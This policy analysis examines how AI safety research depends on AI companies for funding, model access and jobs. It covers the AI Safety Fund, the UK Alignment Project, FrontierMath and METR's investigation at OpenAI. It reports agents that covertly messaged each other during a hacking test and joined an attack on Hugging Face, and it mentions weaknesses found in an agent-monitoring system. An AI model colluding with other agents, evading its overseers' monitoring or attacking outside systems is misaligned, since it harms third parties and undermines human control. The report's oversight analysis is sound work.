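The fund is large compared with the Forum, which now runs it. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, less than the value of the second round alone. The Forum also counts the fund's grants among its achievements in advancing the science of AI safety, so it has a reason to choose projects that reflect well on it. Meridian could also take some credit for a successful grant, but it did not represent the industry.

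### Which safeguards remain

The transfer plainly ended one safeguard. For several others there is no public evidence either way.

| Safeguard | Under Meridian | Since the Forum took over |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator independent of the companies | Yes | Lapsed |
| Donors named | Yes | Survives |
| Winners and their projects named | Promised for the first round | Survives: the Forum named all 11, though not the size of each grant |
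| Open competition | Second round only | Undocumented for future grants |
| Advisory committee | Yes, including experts from AI companies | Undocumented |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Yes | Undocumented |
| Standard grant agreement | Yes | Undocumented |
| Critics of donors may win grants | Promised in all three 2024 calls | Undocumented for future grants |
| Results made public | Promised in 2024 | Undocumented as a general rule |

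The fund's earlier safeguards may still be in place. The 11 winners applied under the old calls, so they probably signed the agreement those calls described, and the Frontier Model Forum may have kept the conflict-of-interest policy without announcing it. But neither the December 2025 announcement nor the Forum's current page on the fund mentions the policy, the committee or the promise to critics. Republishing the policy and the agreement would take almost no effort and would settle several of these questions.

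Another project gives some indication of how the Frontier Model Forum handles publication. In June 2025 the Forum announced that it was funding a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The study would test whether AI helps beginners carry out a biological procedure by giving one group an AI model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results first and decide whether and when to release them. This is a good safeguard because it keeps the decision away from the companies. But the Forum set no deadline for the review, and a finding that a leading model does help beginners would be both the most dangerous to publish and the most awkward for the companies.

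### Narrowly scoped projects

The Forum says it will spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that target urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. The two rounds of grants leave $2.8 million of the $12 million, before deducting the cost of running the fund for two years. That would pay for at most six grants of the size awarded in the second round.

The Frontier Model Forum's page for the fund lists no awards after December 2025. As of late November 2026, the Forum's latest news item was *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is about ways to bypass a model's safeguards and does not discuss the fund.

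The fund has so little money that there is a case for narrow projects. A precise question is more likely to be answered within a year, and six unrelated studies might achieve less than six aimed at the same obstacle. The drawback is that whoever chooses the obstacle has already decided most of what will be studied. Applicants to an open call can suggest ideas the administrator never considered, but if the administrator writes the question, they can compete only over how to answer it.

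### The case for closeness to developers

An administrator close to the developers may know better than an outsider which research is needed. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Much of this information is likely to be confidential. Forum staff who had seen it could fund research on a danger that Meridian would have learned of months later, if at all. Researchers funded through the Forum may also find it easier to get the companies to adopt their tests.

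HEI's history partly supports this argument. Both early outside reviews of HEI advised it to get closer to its sponsors because its work was not relevant enough. AI changes much faster than car engines, so a grant-maker a year out of date would waste more of its money. The second round's long wait shows that a change of administrator can cause delay, but not whether the Forum is normally slow or fast.

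The argument against having the Forum administer the fund also starts from its access to confidential information. Suppose that ten topics look equally important from outside, but reports shared among the companies show that only three are urgent, and one of those three would be embarrassing for the Forum's members. An outside administrator with $2 million can't tell the topics apart, so it gives each of them $200,000. The Forum can tell them apart, and it gives $1 million to each of the two urgent topics that are not embarrassing, leaving nothing for the third.

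| | Outside administrator | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Two urgent topics that embarrass nobody | $400,000 | $2 million |
| One urgent topic that embarrasses members | $200,000 | $0 |
| Seven topics that are not urgent | $1.4 million | $0 |

In this example the Forum spends more than three times as much on urgent research, and would look like the better grant-maker by most measures. But it spends nothing on the topic that most needs funding from outside the companies. Outsiders would not notice the omission, because they don't know which topics are urgent. This could happen even if the Forum's staff were honest, if they found the embarrassing topic a little less promising than the others in a year when their board was also deciding on their budget.

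Whether the fund's closeness to developers is worth the drawbacks therefore depends on what other research gets funded. If governments and independent foundations pay for plenty of research on questions companies dislike, a fund that specialises in what developers find useful does little harm and probably some good. Such a fund becomes a problem if people treat it as the independent check on those developers, as the White House pledge encouraged them to.

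The donors could also have replaced Meridian with another outside administrator and had Forum staff advise it on which problems were urgent. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, does this kind of work. It helped to administer OpenAI's 2026 grant to a British research fund, though it may not have wanted to run the AI Safety Fund. Any new administrator would have charged for the work. That is a fair objection when less than $3 million is left to give away, but a weaker one for the choice made in mid-2025, when the Forum took over about $8 million.

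### A government-run alternative

The British fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the government. The fund pays for research on AI alignment and on ways to keep AI systems under human control. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canadian and British public bodies, philanthropists, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), three times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

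Companies supply a substantial part of the £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21 per cent of the total. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the two companies account for 39 per cent. Anthropic and Microsoft gave undisclosed amounts, so companies' share could be higher. A joint fund at HEI would aim to get about half of its money from companies.

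UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it cut them to 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. A selection board chose 60 to fund. AISI staff who had helped an applicant could not sit on the assessment panel, which is sensible because people tend to favour proposals they have worked on.

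UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. HEI's sponsors have no such right. The guidance does not explain how AISI combines these scores with the panel's. If each funder's score affects only its own money, a company can choose which projects it supports but cannot stop AISI from funding the rest. If the scores are pooled, a company's low score could prevent a project from receiving any funding.

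OpenAI says its money had no influence on selection, and the timing makes this believable. Full applications were due in October 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February, after experts had reviewed the proposals. The extra money paid for more projects from an existing list. This is a good safeguard that any fund could copy, because a donor who arrives after the research questions are set and the proposals are ranked has little left to influence. But it works only once per donor, because OpenAI would be present from the start of any second round, as Anthropic and Amazon were for the first.

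Publication is less well protected. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants that any restrictions will depend on the project and its funding source, and advises them to check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers keep the intellectual property. AISI normally pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so a dispute could quickly leave a small team short of money.

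Two of the seven members of the project's advisory board also have ties to AI developers. Sydney Levine works for Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. The government's list of members gives only Kolter's university post. Finding seven leading experts with no such ties would be hard in a field this small, but the government could easily print the ties beside the members' names.

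| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Meridian until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AISI |
| Total | $12 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Government money | None announced | Yes |
| Latest round | 11 grants from over 100 proposals | 60 grants from over 800 applications |
| Largest usual grant | $600,000 | £1 million |
| Subjects | Technical projects, mostly on dangerous capabilities and misuse | Alignment and control, including theory and some non-technical work |
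| Who selects | Not disclosed since the transfer | A selection board advised by an expert panel; donors may also score |

The main advantage of the British arrangement is that AISI, which holds the money, answers to ministers rather than to the companies. But ministers have their own interests. When the government launched the project, it presented alignment research as a way to keep Britain competitive and to remove lack of trust, which it described as one of the largest barriers to using AI. A government that wants more AI is not a natural opponent of AI companies in the way that EPA was of the carmakers in 1980. It might happily fund research that makes models more reliable but be less keen on research suggesting that people should use them less.

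Government backing has not made the project permanent either. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

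## Dependence on AI companies for model access, computing and jobs

Even if governments and philanthropists paid for all AI safety research, much of it would still depend on AI companies. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. A researcher can buy access to a released AI model in much the same way, but companies don't sell access to models they are still testing or use only internally, or sell the records of how those models behave.

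| What a researcher needs | Who else could supply it | What a refusal can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Nobody | Whether a model is dangerous before the public can use it |
| Logs of a model's actions and reasoning inside the company | Nobody | Why a model misbehaved, and how often |
| Records of safety decisions | Occasionally courts, regulators or whistleblowers | Whether a company keeps its safety promises |
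| Computing credits | Donors, universities, governments | Large experiments and searches for rare behaviour |
| An account that the company won't suspend | Sometimes a cloud company that resells the model | How easily people can misuse a released model |
| A next job | Universities, nonprofits, governments | Criticism that might put off the best-paying employers |

Some companies publish models for anyone to download, which removes most of these problems for those models. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what a company's strongest unreleased model can do.

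Access to computing matters most when researchers study rare behaviour. Suppose that an AI agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and each task costs $10 to run. A researcher would need to run about 30,000 tasks, at a cost of $300,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With $30,000, the chance would be 26 per cent. A company that provides free credits could therefore make such a study fail by providing fewer of them.

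Non-cash gifts such as model access are easy to overlook in accounts that list only cash. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists them. Its *Financial Transparency* values the ChatGPT and Codex access that OpenAI donated in March 2026 at $120,000.

Dependence on AI companies for jobs is the hardest kind to measure. These companies pay so well that nonprofits struggle to compete for staff, as Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, acknowledged in a fundraising post (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). A junior researcher who may apply to Anthropic or OpenAI in two years has a reason to be tactful about both, even if neither has ever funded the researcher's employer.

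### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, built it with money from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch planned to hold back.

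When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. Its contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's role. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented a new model, o3. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch then named OpenAI as the sponsor but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

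Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying, and some might have refused the work if they had known. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that even some named authors of the benchmark's paper were unaware. The secrecy clause only partly explains why contributors were not told. Epoch acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

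A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them. Epoch's staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to, and there is no evidence that it broke that agreement. But Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-back problems a month after OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not have used them to check the score then. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap between the scores does not prove cheating, but it shows that a buyer of the public model could learn little about the one OpenAI had tested.

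The 50 held-back problems are a useful but imprecise safeguard. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would get between 7 and 19 of the 50 right, or 14 to 38 per cent, about 95 per cent of the time. The held-back problems would therefore reveal a large advantage from memorised answers, but not one that raised the model's score on the other problems from 25 to 30 per cent. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them, though that seems unlikely.

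Epoch promised to publish details of industry funding and data access, and to tell future contributors about them before they start work. It also began contacting existing contributors. These changes deal well with the secrecy, but OpenAI still owned the problems, and Epoch needed its written permission to share them. Epoch kept the right to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, which is probably the most valuable term in the contract.

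Epoch AI continued to work for AI companies. Its *Our funding* described contracts with several kinds of organisation, including large AI companies such as Google, although most of its money came from grants and donations. Epoch can now turn a company down more easily because it has since received a $22.7 million gift for general support, which its *Support us* dates to October 2026 and attributes to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

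### Fees, donations and free credits

Organisations that test AI models disagree about whether to charge the developers. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept free model access and large amounts of free computing credit. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but its policy used to be less strict. Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

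Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deceiving their users, generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) prohibits payment that depends on its findings and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers pooled money. The month it published these norms, Apollo won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include companies whose models Apollo has tested.

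AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, accepts credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and argues that companies should not evaluate their own work (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Refusing cash is probably easier for AVERI than for an evaluator with a large technical staff. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank working out how to make audits effective and universal.

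The best argument for evaluators charging AI companies is that the companies create the risk and can afford to have it checked. Apollo wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries. In accountancy, for example, the audited company pays. Philanthropists have their own preferences and may lose interest or run out of money. A fee also makes the relationship explicit, whereas an evaluator that relies on free credits may feel indebted to the company.

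The best argument against charging companies for evaluations is that evaluators may be tempted to please them to get repeat business. Many of Gujarat's auditors gave in to this temptation. Apollo's rule that pay can't depend on the result is sensible, but it does not stop a disappointed customer from hiring someone else next time. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites Enron as a warning about financial dependence and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. The industry would still pay, but no evaluator would have a particular customer to please, as long as the companies did not choose who did each assessment.

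On balance, METR's policy of refusing fees is safer while donors are generous. They currently are: METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its updates page. But refusing fees solves only the money problem, not dependence on AI companies for model access, computing and jobs.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

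METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 of free credits. That is not much less than the average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round, and a university team would have struggled to pay it. METR could have paid, since the amount was less than 1 per cent of what it had just raised, but it could not have bought the agents' transcripts at any price.

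OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Arguably, the public most needed to know whether those plans would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company.

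In a letter to OpenAI that September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. This is a little harsher than METR's account, in which the agreed period was longer but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

OpenAI also deserves some credit. The first visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also let METR publish the embarrassing findings.

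In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that it needs good relationships with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. Although no fee was involved, these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and answered questions about how they used those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop.

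The companies had no right to approve this report. This was an improvement on older agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. The published report would look much the same if a fifth company had joined, seen a worrying draft and left.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. IIHS publishes such comparisons for cars. A ranking of AI developers by how well they control their own agents would be at least as useful, and METR had some of the information needed to make one. This is a clear case of access biasing the agenda of an organisation that takes no money from the companies it studies.

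Companies can also influence what evaluators publish in more routine work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors publishing detailed results after the company has reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. Both are legitimate reasons for a review, but a long list of corrections delays publication, and an evaluator who hopes for early access to the next model has little reason to dispute each one.

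### Three dismissals

An outside investigator depends on people inside the company to find the right data and explain it. METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

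OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. In a later statement, it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company has not published details. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

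The three researchers gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

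In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had never knowingly overstepped their roles in dealing with outsiders. They said the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

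Outsiders cannot tell who is right because neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute. Employees can break confidentiality rules while doing useful safety work, and companies can enforce those rules selectively. Even by the researchers' account, contact with METR was the stated reason in only one of the three cases. The dispute does not cast doubt on METR's findings, which were public before the dismissals.

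OpenAI had not cut METR off entirely. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. The testers may have done the work before October, so the results are better evidence that OpenAI still allowed publication than that it still allowed access.

OpenAI's three dismissals are most likely to harm the next investigation. Suppose an evaluator asks an OpenAI employee whether a data set is complete, and the employee knows of a second one but isn't sure whether mentioning it is allowed. Before October the employee might have mentioned it and checked afterwards. Now it is safer to answer only the exact question, as former employees said Meta's researchers did during the election studies. This would be true even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, because its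 staff don't know what those grounds were. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would require very little of the company.

### Protection for people who test models

AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid breaking a model's safeguards, but researchers often have to do this to test whether the safeguards work. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend anyone who does this in good faith.

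Researchers who test AI companies' models have some protection from retaliation. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people with computer hacking for good-faith security research. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue, and a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users may not count as security research. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing or publishing, if the evaluators follow certain rules. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

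This kind of protection makes it safer to ask awkward questions about released models, but it does not provide access to unreleased ones or help employees who talk to outsiders. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars large developers from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can address it. The law does not cover reports to nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

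### A right to access

A legal right to access models would help research more than protection from lawsuits, because a company could not withdraw access after a harsh report. The EU's AI Act now gives regulators such a right. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access for them. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. But academics can't invoke these powers themselves, so they would get access this way only if the Commission wanted to investigate the same question.

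Social media researchers have better access because of the EU's Digital Services Act. The nearest equivalent for AI is another commitment in the code of practice, under which signatories give independent evaluators free access to some models. However, each company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the commitment mainly covers models already on the market.

Contracts could fill some of the gap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. A public promise is better than an invitation for each incident, but a contract would be harder to abandon. The contract could run for several years, let the evaluator decide what to investigate, and require the company to announce any withdrawal. METR's 2026 agreements show that developers will give up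 the right to approve a report, but none is known to have given up control of an investigation's scope.

After a serious incident, it seems hard to defend making investigators wait for the company's invitation. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. No body in the United States has comparable powers over AI incidents. California legislators have been considering a framework for independent organisations that would verify AI developers' safety, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

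### A public body in between

A public body could hold model access and allocate it to researchers, much as UK Research and Innovation now distributes the gambling levy's research money. Researchers would apply to the body with their questions, and the company would not know who had written a critical paper, or at least could not punish the author by refusing their next request.

Some partial safeguards against this dependence exist. UK AISI tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, who could stop cooperating. It does most of this testing itself rather than passing the access on to academics. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives academics time on powerful computers. Companies including Microsoft and OpenAI contributed some of the resources, but they do not choose each recipient.

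The main difficulty is security. A developer has good reason not to let dozens of university teams handle its most valuable secret, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how much work even one evaluator puts into protecting what it is given. The policy sorts information into six levels of secrecy and also covers METR's relationships with AI companies. A public body could run a secure room, like the one Krewski's team had for the Six Cities data, where researchers could work with a model but not take it away. This would suit studies of a model's behaviour, but not a quick investigation of a live incident.

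### Moving between evaluators and companies

Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at UK AISI. Brundage moved the other way, from OpenAI to AVERI. These moves spread knowledge, and an evaluator who has worked at a developer knows which records to ask for. They also mean many evaluators are judging a possible future employer.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The restriction falls on the firm, so auditors remain free to take jobs with the companies they audit. This matters in California, where the law voids most contracts that would prevent such moves.

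Copying the rule unchanged would be a mistake, because so few groups can test a frontier model. If METR had to stop evaluating OpenAI for a year whenever one of METR's senior staff moved there, OpenAI could sideline its best-informed critic by hiring one person.

A narrower rule would bar people from evaluating any company with which they are discussing a job, and require them to disclose recent employers and shareholdings. Apollo already excludes staff with a financial interest in the company being evaluated. A pending offer of a much higher salary is arguably such an interest, but Apollo's published norms do not mention job offers.
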